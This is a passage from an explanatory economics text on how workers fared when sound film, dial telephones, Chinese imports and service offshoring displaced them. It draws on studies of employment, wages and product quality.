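A talking film offered speech, songs and sound effects that no orchestra could supply. People who paid to hear Al Jolson were buying a new product, not a cheaper version of a silent film. For audiences, its overall quality may have been higher even if its music was worse, in which case they gave up nothing by choosing it.

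Recorded film music sounded worse than a good live orchestra, because the loudspeakers of 1929 reproduced only part of the range of sound. But many towns had never had a good orchestra. A recorded orchestra may have been an improvement where a single pianist had accompanied films.

This defence of the talking film doesn't cover everything that theatres did. Some films had a recorded score and no dialogue, and theatres also dismissed the players who had accompanied stage acts. In those cases a recording replaced live music directly, or nothing did. Audiences could seldom choose between a talking film preceded by a live band and the same film without one, so the attendance figures show that they liked talking films but not much about how they rated the music. I think the musicians were right that theatres had made one part of the show worse, but that part mattered much less to most customers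 than hearing the actors speak.

The British Musicians' Union had seen the danger before sound films arrived. In 1925 its journal warned that no organisation could stand against "public tastes, caprice, and fashion" (quoted in Izod, *Screen Tests*).

### From the operator to the caller

To make a call on a manual telephone, a subscriber lifted the receiver, which lit a lamp on a switchboard. An operator asked for the number and plugged a cord into the right socket. If the number belonged to a different exchange, she passed the call to a second operator there, who rang the line. The first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times.

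*Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes telephone operators who, besides connecting calls, tracked down subscribers around town, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police. With a dial telephone, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to complete the circuit. The caller now had to find the number, dial it correctly and start again after a mistake. Managers at the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephones, had long disliked automatic switching partly because it gave customers this work.

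Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain why AT&T changed its mind about automatic equipment. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. Large cities therefore needed more and more operators per call, while operators' wages were rising. By 1917 automatic equipment could also match operators on speed and errors. AT&T then began recommending it for large cities, expecting it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%.

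Telephone companies had to teach people to dial, using newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented it. In May 1930 the United States Senate passed a resolution to have its dial telephones removed, complaining that senators had "to perform the duties of telephone operators". The telephone company eventually offered the senators telephones that could be used with or without the dial.

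Most callers probably lost no time by dialling for themselves, because they had previously had to wait for an operator and tell her the number. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Callers did lose the personal service, which a comparison of connection times and wrong numbers doesn't measure.

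### What happened in the cities that switched

The same article measures how dialling affected women who had worked as operators and women who might have become operators. AT&T was the largest employer in the United States in the early 1920s, and operators made up about half its workforce. The study focuses on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, because the companies hired mostly from this group. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. In 1920, about 4% of the working women in the group studied were operators.

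Each local company decided when to switch an exchange to dial, and the changeover took a few minutes. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it usually covered the whole city at once. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these changes from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Of the 2,845 cities in their main sample, 261 had switched by 1940. Similar cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

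Because the timing was staggered, the economists could use a difference-in-differences comparison. They compared the change in young women's work between censuses in cities that switched with the change over the same period in cities that hadn't. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so they adjusted for population. Before the switch, employment rates had moved in much the same way in both groups of cities, which makes it more believable that the switch to dial caused the later differences.

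The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% almost immediately and didn't recover. About 2% of all jobs held by this group disappeared. The loss of openings affected more people than the job cuts did, because up to 40% of operators had left each year and the companies had constantly hired replacements.

#### The women already at the switchboards

Individual women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already matched many of the records. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. They then checked how that comparison differed in cities that had kept manual service.

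Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone-company operators than they would otherwise have been, a drop of about a third. Women who had been over 25 at the start suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

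The machine removed most of the young operators' jobs, but many of the women would have left within ten years anyway, which may help explain why these effects look small. The measure of pay is also crude. The census recorded no wages before 1940, so the study uses the typical earnings of each occupation and misses any pay cut a woman took while staying in the same one. The article also quotes a survey from the time that gives more detail on the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 had returned to the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

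#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The employment estimate has a wide margin of error, though, and only just excludes a fall as large as the loss of operating jobs.

Growth in other jobs made up for the lost operator jobs. Among young working women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by about 0.8 and the share in typing and secretarial work by about 0.5. Secretarial jobs paid about as well as operating, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to take them. Much of the secretarial growth came in local industries that hadn't employed such workers before. Doctors, for instance, were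 starting to hire medical stenographers. This looks like the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, although typists later faced competition from the word processor.

The recovery depended on other employers wanting workers. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Wages elsewhere showed no clear decline, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a 10% drop.

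### Who kept the work, and at what price

The tool-user claim fits a few of the musicians. Neatorama's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* (2012) quotes the union's complaint that "300 musicians in Hollywood" were recording the soundtracks. Their skill still earned them a very good living, but one recording could play in thousands of cinemas, where projectionists ran the equipment. Playing better helped a violinist compete for one of the recording jobs but did not create more of them.

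Telephone customers, rather than operators, learned to use the new tool. The exchanges also needed technicians to maintain the switches, but the companies hired men almost exclusively for these jobs. Experience protected some operators, because long-distance, emergency and information calls still needed a person and were harder to handle. The share of telephone-company operators who were young women from the group in the study fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940. Older operators therefore did most of the remaining work, even though losing the job did the most damage to women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it.

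Growth in telephone use hid much of the displacement for a while. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, despite the introduction of dial telephones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that the Bell companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each had handled only as many calls as in 1921. Price's figures, which cover more kinds of operator, peak at about 342,000 around mid-century and fall to 40,000 by 1984.

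Music became far cheaper for theatres with large orchestras, whether or not they passed any of the savings on to audiences. Telephone subscribers usually paid more after automation, because the companies used the cost of the new equipment to persuade regulators to allow higher rates. Most cities had only one telephone company, so subscribers there who preferred an operator couldn't keep one by paying extra.

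## Factory workers and imports from low-wage countries

Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, adjusted for inflation. Over the same period, the number of factory workers in the United States fell from 18.3 million to 13.9 million, and by 2011 it was 11.4 million.

China had been moving from central planning towards a market economy since the 1980s. More than 150 million people left the countryside for its cities, and foreign companies gained the right to operate there. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes two political decisions that then helped Chinese exporters further. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, which ended the risk of a sudden jump in tariffs, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many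 economists expected American workers to cope by moving to other industries or towns.

These workers' jobs were now being done by people in a country where income per head was less than a twentieth of the American level, and there was no new machine for the workers to learn. The case is therefore mostly a test of the claim that jobs go to cheaper producers. Economists have measured it far more thoroughly than the case of the stocking knitters.

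### Counting the lost jobs

Factory jobs disappeared as imports rose, but that alone is weak evidence that imports caused the losses, because machines were replacing factory workers too. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most people both live and work, and compared them. Some zones made toys, furniture or luggage, which China exported in huge quantities, while others made things that China hardly sold.

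To measure each zone's exposure, they took the growth in Chinese imports in every industry and shared it out according to where that industry's American workers were:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's workers × growth in imports) / all workers in the zone.

Suppose that furniture imports grow by $1 billion and a zone with 50,000 workers has a tenth of the country's furniture workers. Its share of the increase is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker.

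Imports also grow when Americans simply buy more. In a housing boom, people buy more sofas from both China and North Carolina, so imports and American jobs rise together, and comparing the two hides some of the harm from imports. To address this, the economists looked at what China sold to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If sales of Chinese sofas were growing in all of them at once, the most likely reason was that Chinese factories had become more competitive. The economists used only the part of American import growth that they could predict from China's sales to those countries. They also checked that the zones later hit hardest by Chinese imports hadn't already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

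Economists found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese imports per worker grew by $1,140 in the 1990s and by $1,839 between 2000 and 2007, which would explain 44% of the fall in that share from 1990 to 2007. These economists preferred a more cautious estimate that counts only the 48% of import growth they could trace to changes in China. By that estimate, Chinese imports explain 21% of the fall, or 548,000 factory jobs lost in the 1990s and another 982,000 between 2000 and 2007.

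Both figures assume that trade with China did not create factory jobs in the less exposed zones. Comparing zones shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, so any factory jobs created in the others would make the national loss smaller. Trade probably didn't create many, since American exports to China had reached only $57 billion by 2007. A later article by Daron Acemoglu and four co-authors, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), estimated a larger loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Its period ends four years later, and it also counts jobs lost at suppliers and at local businesses where factory workers had spent their wages.

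Zones with many routine jobs, which computers and machines take over most easily, also lost more factory work. But the effect of imports stayed about the same size after the economists allowed for this, so automation doesn't explain the losses linked to imports. American factory workers were losing jobs to Chinese workers and to machines at the same time, often in different places.

Among rich countries, Britain and the United States had large job losses. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they sold much more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their factories could buy cheap Chinese parts.

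### Were the imported goods worse?

Economists have often used price as a stand-in for quality, but this can be badly misleading. In 1999 the United States imported one kind of women's trousers from Malaysia at $146 a dozen and from Portugal at $371. The Portuguese trousers may have been better, but Portuguese clothing workers also earned nearly twice as much as Malaysian ones, so higher wages accounted for some of the price difference. American importers bought more than 82,000 dozen from Malaysia and 865 dozen from Portugal.

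Khandelwal (2010), in *The Long and Short (of) Quality Ladders*, uses this example to argue for looking at price and sales together. If two countries charge the same for a product and one of them sells far more, buyers presumably think its version is better. In simplified form, the difference in quality between versions A and B is

quality of B − quality of A = ln(B's market share / A's market share) + b × (B's price − A's price),

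where b measures how strongly a higher price puts buyers off. Say that b is 0.05 per dollar, A costs $20 and B costs $40. If they sell equally well, B scores 1 point higher, because buyers are paying an extra $20 for it. If B sells only a fifth as much as A, the first term is about −1.6, and B scores 0.6 points lower in spite of costing twice as much.

Khandelwal estimated this separately for 1,059 industries, using American import records from 1989 to 2001. The full version accounts for some products being closer substitutes than others. It also adjusts for the exporting country's population. A single customs code can cover dozens of styles and colours, and a large country sells more of them, which raises its market share even if none of them is especially good.

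Richer countries sold better goods on average. China's goods were below average in quality with the population adjustment but above average without it, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

The rule that cheaper products are worse also had plenty of exceptions. Canadian shoes cost 27% more than the average imported pair but scored below average on quality. In one category of leather shoes, Chinese shoes scored high and Belgian shoes, the most expensive, scored low. Belgian shoes still had a few customers, probably because some people liked the style. "Quality" here means whatever makes the average buyer prefer one product to another at the same price, including a well-advertised brand.

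#### Short and long quality ladders

A product's quality ladder is the distance between its best and worst versions. Slippers have a short ladder because a manufacturer can improve a slipper only so much. The ladder for household audio and video equipment is three times as long.

Khandelwal then compared how American employment changed across industries when countries with less than 5% of American income per head gained market share. In an industry with an average quality ladder, a gain of ten percentage points went with a 6% fall in employment. Where the ladder was one standard deviation longer than average, employment fell by only 1.4%. The same gain would cut employment in slippers by 13% more than in audio and video equipment.

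Low-wage producers took the most jobs where their goods could come close to matching American ones. The buyer's formula leads to the same pattern, since the cheap version wins more buyers when the quality gap is small. Slipper makers and television makers lost work at different rates, which would not have happened if jobs went to the cheapest producer regardless of quality.

These estimates may be off because low-wage imports may grow when an American industry is already in trouble for some other reason. Khandelwal tried to correct for this using tariffs, freight costs and exchange rates, which affect imports but don't depend on how American factories are doing. In the basic corrected version, employment in the average industry rises by 27% when low-wage imports gain ten points, which is very hard to believe. The three measures predicted imports too poorly to support a reliable estimate.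 They worked better after Khandelwal also allowed for how much machinery each industry used, and in that version employment in short-ladder industries again fell further, by 23%. The direction of the result seems solid, but the 6% and 1.4% are rough.

### Custom goods and research

Even within one industry, some producers were much safer from cheap imports than others. In *An Alternative Theory of the Plant Size Distribution*, Holmes and Stevens (2014) argue that large plants make standard goods in long runs, while small plants make custom or specialty goods, often for customers nearby. They estimated a model of this kind from confidential census data. Economists usually explain large plants as more productive, which would suggest that small ones close first when cheap imports arrive.

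In the industries where Chinese imports surged between 1997 and 2007, large plants making standard goods suffered most. An earlier version of the paper by Holmes and Stevens describes them as "decimated", while small specialty plants lost relatively little. A factory in Guangdong can fill a container with identical bookcases more cheaply than one in Virginia can, but it is poorly suited to building a single bookcase to fit around a customer's chimney.

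Research spending also helped American manufacturers withstand Chinese imports. *Can Innovation Help U.S. Manufacturing Firms Escape Import Competition from China?* (Hombert and Matray, 2018) compares firms that had built up different amounts of research over the years. Successful firms can afford more research and might have survived anyway, so the study relies on differences in spending that came from changes in tax rules. Chinese imports slowed sales growth and cut profits, but the damage was about half as large for firms in the top quarter for research as for those in the bottom quarter. The research-heavy firms also cut fewer jobs, apparently because they could make their products more distinct from Chinese ones. This fits with Khandelwal's finding that industries with more research tend to have longer quality ladders, although research and the other usual industry characteristics explain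 very little of the variation in ladder length.

This is some comfort to firms but less to their employees, because the firm decides whether to fund research or take custom orders. A machinist in a slipper factory could not make those decisions. Good work protected jobs mainly where skill could improve the product and the employer had already invested in quality.

### Generic medicines

Khandelwal infers quality from what people buy, so a defect that buyers can't see doesn't lower a product's quality score. Generic medicines, which are copies of drugs whose patents have run out, are a better example of hidden quality. Patients seldom know which country a tablet came from, and they can't test its quality. Regulators tell them that all approved versions are equivalent, so price is the obvious way to choose.

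Production of generic drugs has been moving steadily from rich countries to poorer ones, above all to India. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) examined whether the place of manufacture made a difference to serious adverse events, in which a patient taking the drug is hospitalized, becomes disabled or dies. ScienceAlert reports that the study covered 2,443 generics, and that those made in India had 54% more serious adverse events than those made in the United States.

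Older generics accounted for the difference, according to the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers works. Another researcher, John Gray, suggests a reason in IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India*. As older drugs keep getting cheaper, competition over costs intensifies, and manufacturers may compromise on quality. If Gray is right, they can do this because buyers can't tell good tablets from bad ones. A firm that spent more on quality control would have higher costs and no way to show pharmacists that its tablets were better.

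The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, objected. In a statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards*, it said that American regulators apply the same approval standards in both countries, as the study acknowledges, and that Indian plants face much more scrutiny than others. The alliance has an interest in saying so, but the first point is true. It doesn't answer the study, because the study found the problem in older drugs, and a drug can meet the standard when it is approved and get worse ten years later. The strength of the second point depends on the kind of scrutiny the plants get. Technology Networks' *Generic drugs produced in India linked to more severe adverse events* explains that American inspectors arrange their overseas visits in advance, which gives manufacturers time to hide problems.

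A stronger objection than the alliance's is that an adverse event report records that a patient fell ill while taking a drug, but doesn't establish that the drug caused the illness. If sicker patients were more likely to get the Indian-made versions, those versions would have more reports even if the tablets were identical. The researchers compared equivalent drugs, which removes many other differences, but they did not test any tablets. The country of manufacture is also only a rough guide to quality, since Gray says there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States. The study is a good reason to start testing drugs, but not to avoid every Indian medicine.

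Even researchers have had trouble seeing this kind of quality. Ball (2025), a co-author of the study, told a Senate committee that it had gone unstudied because it is so difficult to find out where a company makes a given drug. Ball wants the regulator to publish each drug's country of manufacture and quality, so that good manufacturers have something to gain. Joseph Hume proposed something similar in 1819, a legal mark for well-made stockings. Such a scheme might be cheaper now. In later Senate testimony, Clark (2026) described independent chemical tests that reached a conclusion in weeks, when it had otherwise taken years.

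The study didn't count jobs, so it doesn't show how many American pharmaceutical workers lost theirs to lower-quality production. It does suggest that a cheaper producer can win customers with a worse product when the customers can't tell it is worse.

### Which workers lost the most

The comparison of commuting zones shows what happened to places but reveals little about individuals. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014) used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people who had worked steadily around 1990. They grouped these workers by their industry before the surge in imports and added up each person's earnings from all employers from 1992 to 2007.

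The study compared factory workers in a heavily exposed industry (at the 75th percentile of exposure) with similar people in a lightly exposed one (at the 25th). Over the 16 years, the first group earned less, by a total of 46% of one year's starting pay. This is an average, and outcomes differed greatly between low-paid and high-paid workers. The table gives the losses in years of starting pay, calculated from the study's estimates.

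| Pay before the surge | At the original employer | At all later employers | Total over 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Middle third | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Highest third | −0.6 | +0.6 | about 0 |

The three groups lost about the same amount at their original employer, so high pay, which usually goes with education and skill, didn't protect workers' earnings there. The best-paid workers recovered because they could leave, and most found equally good pay outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid workers tended to move to another factory, where they faced Chinese competition again. They may have stayed in manufacturing because it still paid them better than anything else they could get.

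This result fits poorly with the tool-user claim, because skill helped people leave the industry rather than keep a job in it. Length of service also mattered. People who had been with their employer for less than five years lost nearly nine times as much, relative to their pay, as people who had been there longer.

Government help made up for little of this. Autor and colleagues estimated in *The China Syndrome* that, in the zones hit by Chinese imports, spending on disability benefits rose by more than thirty times as much as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Among the steady workers in the Social Security records, disability benefits replaced about 5% of the lost income.

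### Places recovered and people mostly didn't

For years the research only used data up to about 2007, when the surge in imports slowed, and it wasn't clear whether the damage would last. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to 2019 with records that track workers as they change jobs, industries and towns.

They compare zones whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. By 2010, the more exposed zone had lost 0.8 factory jobs and gained 0.5 other jobs for every 100 working-age residents in 2000, relative to the less exposed zone. By 2019, it had lost 1.4 factory jobs and gained 3.5 others. The more exposed places more than recovered in number of jobs, mostly after 2014.

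The new jobs were in schools, clinics, shops and restaurants, and more than half were in the lowest third of the national pay range. They went mainly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants finding their first American job, and few went to former factory workers. Women, Hispanic workers and college graduates did especially well. Because the population had also grown, the share of working-age residents with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019 than it would have been without the import competition, although that estimate is only borderline significant.

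People who had worked in the factories in 2000 became less likely to take a job in another zone, though economists had expected them to move away to find work. More of them switched to other kinds of work near home, often for lower pay. Their employment rate was about a percentage point lower in 2010 and had mostly caught up by 2019, but those who had started on low or middling pay were still less likely to have reached a high-paying job.

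Most of the long-run fall in factory employment came from reduced hiring, as fewer young, American-born white men without degrees started factory jobs. Telephone companies had similarly cut their switchboard staff by no longer hiring young women to replace operators who left. But the young women who would once have become operators found other work almost at once, while places that competed with China took more than a decade to adjust.

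Towns that lost their factories gained many other jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest, but cannot show, that this happened because ageing factory workers stayed in town and began to draw public pensions and health insurance. In their account, this money came from outside the town and paid for nurses and care workers, whose families then needed schools.

### What shoppers saved

In *Estimating US Consumer Gains from Chinese Imports* (2019), Liang Bai and Sebastian Stumpner used barcode records of American purchases to estimate that Chinese imports lowered the price of traded consumer goods by 0.19 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2015, or about 2% over the whole period. Shoppers across the country got this saving, including those who had lost factory jobs, but it applied only to goods, not to rent or medical bills. The lowest-paid workers in heavily exposed industries had lost 1.2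 years of pay over 16 years, an average of about 7.5% of their starting pay each year.

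## Programmers, transcribers and radiologists exposed to offshoring

Most services, unlike factory goods, once had to come from somebody nearby. In the 1990s cheap data links removed that limit for any service that could be delivered as a file or by telephone. American programmers, typists and accountants began to compete with educated people in India who earned a fraction of their pay, and by the 2004 presidential election offshoring was a campaign issue.

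### The forecasts

The best-known forecast came from the technology research company Forrester, whose analyst John McCarthy predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. In May 2004 Forrester raised the forecast to 3.4 million and estimated that 315,000 jobs had already moved by the end of 2003. Part of its evidence came from four trips to India to meet suppliers, who had good reason to expect growth. Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating* lists 1.6 million of the losses in office work and 542,000 in IT.

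Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, estimated how many American jobs could move offshore. His first rough estimate, in 2006, was 42 to 56 million. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable* (2007), he rated 817 occupations one at a time and cut the estimate to between 29 and 38 million, or 22 to 29% of all American jobs. He expected far fewer to leave in practice.

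Blinder and a research assistant first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as nurses and farmers do. Those jobs scored 25 or less out of 100. For the rest, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues. Editors scored above 75 because they don't have to be. Factory workers do, so their score depended on whether the whole factory could move.

| Score | Could the work move abroad? | Examples | US workers in 2004 |
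|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100 | Yes, one worker at a time | Programmers (100), medical transcribers (95) | 8.2 million |
| 51–75 | Yes, if the whole workplace moves | Accountants (72), most factory workers | 20.7 million |
| 26–50 | Probably not | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
| 0–25 | No | Nurses, taxi drivers | 92.6 million |

Blinder counted a service as movable only if it could be delivered electronically "with little or no degradation in quality", so a high score means he expected only a small quality gap. He rated college teaching as safe because he believed, or at least hoped, that a lecture lost too much over a screen.

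By this measure, occupations with more educated workers were about as exposed to offshoring as others. The correlation between an occupation's score and its workers' schooling was 0.08, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match. The correlation with wages was 0.01.

Blinder admitted that his ratings were personal judgements. He hired a human-resources professional to rate the same occupations independently, and among those that both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. A purely mechanical index did worse, placing telemarketers 208th out of 259 for ease of offshoring when companies were already moving call centres abroad.

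### What happened to the occupations

*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched Blinder's offshorability scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the following decade. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes the New York Times as reporting that, of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with usable data, 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk, and together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next tier had gained more than 1.5 million.

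Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which published the report and benefits when firms are comfortable hiring remotely. The employment figures are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison, but they are harder to interpret. Many of the jobs that were easiest to send abroad were in computing, where demand was growing anyway, and that growth could have hidden a good deal of offshoring. Without offshoring to India, America might have employed many more programmers. Forrester's forecast has a similar problem, because there is no official count of jobs moved abroad.

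The jobs that Blinder had rated easiest to offshore did change in one respect, with the largest rise in the share of people working from home. Employers had become able to send this work to places such as Bangalore, but their own employees did quite a lot of it from home.

On Upwork, where an Indian freelancer is as easy to hire as an American one, American clients hired more people from the United States than from any other country. Clients elsewhere hired about as many Americans as Indians. Ozimek attributes this to language, shared culture and skill, and argues that quality matters more in such work than in manufacturing. The hiring pattern counts against the claim that jobs go to cheaper producers regardless of quality, since many of these clients could see much lower prices and still paid more.

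### The workers behind the totals

An occupation can grow while some of its workers are displaced. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2017) looked for such workers by comparing the growth of US service imports from China and India with what happened to individual workers between one March and the next, from 1996 to 2007. They could match imports to workers because the US government asks firms which kinds of service they buy from abroad, and most of these kinds correspond to an occupation.

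They estimate that ten years of rising imports increased moves into lower-paying occupations by 16%. The risk of becoming unemployed rose by almost a percentage point, enough to lift white-collar unemployment from 3.0% to 3.9%. Earnings fell by only 2.3% for people who stayed in their occupation, but by 15% for those who moved to a lower-paying one and 43% for those who became unemployed. The data follow each person for only one year, so they don't show how long the losses lasted.

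Fear of competition might also have held down the pay of people who kept their jobs. Blinder found that the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14% less in 2004 than others with the same education. But Liu and Trefler note that a later survey by Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger found no connection between offshorability and earnings, so the 14% penalty is doubtful.

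In *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* (2013), Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues used Danish records to follow, over time, the employees of manufacturers that bought parts and materials from abroad. Successful firms tend to import more and pay better, which can hide the harm that offshoring does to wages. To get around this problem, the economists relied on the fact that most imported inputs had only one Danish buyer. If shipping titanium hinges from Japan becomes cheaper, and only one Danish firm uses them, that firm has a new reason to offshore that its rivals lack.

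When a firm doubled its offshoring, its workers without higher education could expect wage losses of 11.5% over five years, including the cost of losing their jobs, compared with 1.44% for workers with higher education. Occupations that drew on mathematics, social science or languages gained from offshoring, but not those that drew on natural science and engineering.

Blinder found that skilled jobs were just as easy to offshore as unskilled ones. In Denmark, however, a degree seems to have helped workers once their employer had sent work abroad. The Danish firms were buying goods, so the result may not carry over to a bank that offshores its programming.

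### What offshore software cost

Blinder gave programming the highest possible score for exposure to offshoring, and the apparent savings were large. In one case, an Indian developer's salary was an eighth of an American's. *Cost Savings in Global Software Engineering* (Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin, 2015) reviewed more than 500 papers on software projects spread across countries and found only 14 with evidence on whether the client had saved money. About half of the 14 found that the client had and half that it had not, and none published enough about pay and productivity for anyone to check the calculations.

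The results varied widely. A Norwegian client saved 35 to 40% by having Russian developers continue work on its payroll system. Philips, with more than 200 projects, found that spreading development across sites cost two to three times as much as keeping it in one place. Projects with clear specifications tended to do better, although Nokia also saved money on some complex ones.

Foreign suppliers sometimes quoted a quarter of the domestic price, but most case studies reported savings of 15 to 30%, usually after some early projects that saved nothing. If both figures applied to a job that would cost $100 at home, the client would pay the supplier $25 and spend another $45 to $60 on making the arrangement work. The client would save $15 to $30, which is between a fifth and two fifths of the $75 difference in price.

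*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) examines the extra costs of six projects at a German financial company. The company's staff had to specify the software, teach the Indian programmers about the business, coordinate the two teams and check the results. Most of the extra costs had nothing to do with suppliers cheating. They were much higher when a project depended on knowledge specific to the company. Managers could teach the supplier that knowledge or write specifications so detailed that the supplier didn't need it, but both took up their own staff's time.

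*What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring* (2015) describes a Dutch software company whose Indian team took three years to become as cheap per hour as its own staff, with all costs counted. The company took five years to come close to breaking even. The main cost to control was training replacements for offshore programmers who resigned.

Some firms gained nothing from offshoring. Tormod Svensen, an operations director at DNV GL Software, told Šmite and colleagues that his company had once offshored pure coding, but the time it spent on specifications and checking cancelled out any gain.

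### Was the offshore code worse?

Michael Cusumano and three colleagues surveyed 104 software projects around the world in 2003 and asked how many defects customers had reported in the first year. The median was about 26 defects per 100,000 lines of code for Indian projects, 40 for American projects and 2 for Japanese projects. The researchers had at first counted unanswered questions as zero defects, which made the overall rate look five times better than it was, and a columnist at eWeek later corrected an earlier report of the results.

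The corrected figures make it hard to argue that Indian programmers as such wrote worse code, but they don't show that sending a given project to India would reduce its bugs. The sample wasn't random, and leading Indian software firms had invested heavily in formal quality procedures to win foreign clients.

*Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that offshore work by outside suppliers is lower in quality, and that quality drops further as teams spread over more places and time zones. Companies that offshore to their own foreign offices tend to do better because they work on building trust and handling cultural differences from the start.

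Distance probably caused more of the trouble than the programmers did, which would explain why the evidence conflicts. A team in one office in Bangalore could write sound software, but misunderstandings were more common when half the team was in Ohio. Many clients accepted the worse result, at least for a while, and paid for rework later.

### Which programmers kept their jobs

McCarthy made a claim about programmers close to the tool-user claim, except that the new tool to master was in effect a team of cheaper programmers. In Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore*, he said programmers would have opportunities "if they evolve", by learning about business instead of staying in "their little technology cocoons". He thought the survivors would be those who could manage offshore projects.

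American statistics separate programmers, who mainly turn a design into code, from software developers, who also work out what the software should do. Blinder gave programmers a score of 100 for offshorability and developers, then called software engineers, 74. In 2004 there were about 389,000 programmers and 777,000 software engineers. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 120,000 programmers and well over 1.6 million developers.

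Some of this apparent success for McCarthy's advice is only a change in labels, because the bureau revised its categories in between and many people became developers when their employer changed their job title. Offshoring also can't explain all of the remaining fall. Levanon lists programmers, web developers and software testers among the occupations that have contracted recently, and argues that a job is vulnerable when specifying and verifying its output takes little human judgement. That description fits both the work that was easiest to send to India and the work that is easiest to give to an AI model.

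Overall software employment has kept growing. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal column, puts it at a record high. Growth was proportionally far greater in India, where software employment rose by around 35% a year in the decade to the mid-2000s. By then, Indian software exporters employed about 700,000 people.

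Median pay for American programmers hardly changed after inflation, going from about $63,000 in 2004 to just under $100,000 in 2023. Knowing the client's business probably helped programmers keep their jobs, because offshore suppliers found that knowledge hardest to acquire. Being able to write good code from someone else's specification protected them much less.

### Medical transcription

Doctors used to dictate their notes after seeing a patient, and a transcriber typed them up. From the 1990s, American transcription companies sent many of the recordings to India, where typists could work through the American night and return the notes by morning.

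Hospitals didn't always know who was transcribing their records. In 2003 a transcriber in Pakistan threatened to publish patient records from a San Francisco hospital because a middleman hadn't paid her. The hospital had hired a Californian company, which passed the work to a subcontractor, and from there it went abroad. Contracts usually required an accuracy of at least 98% wherever the transcriber lived, but good comparisons of Indian and American error rates are lacking.

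Offshoring didn't noticeably reduce the number of medical transcribers in the United States at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 105,000 in both 2004 and 2008, and their median pay rose from $13.64 an hour to $15.41, roughly in line with inflation. Health care was growing, and doctors were dictating more.

The fall came as speech-recognition software and electronic records spread. The software produced a draft, which the transcriber corrected while listening to the recording. Employers paid by the line, commonly about half as much for a corrected line as for a typed one. A transcriber who became twice as fast with the software therefore earned the same as before, and the employer needed half as many transcribers.

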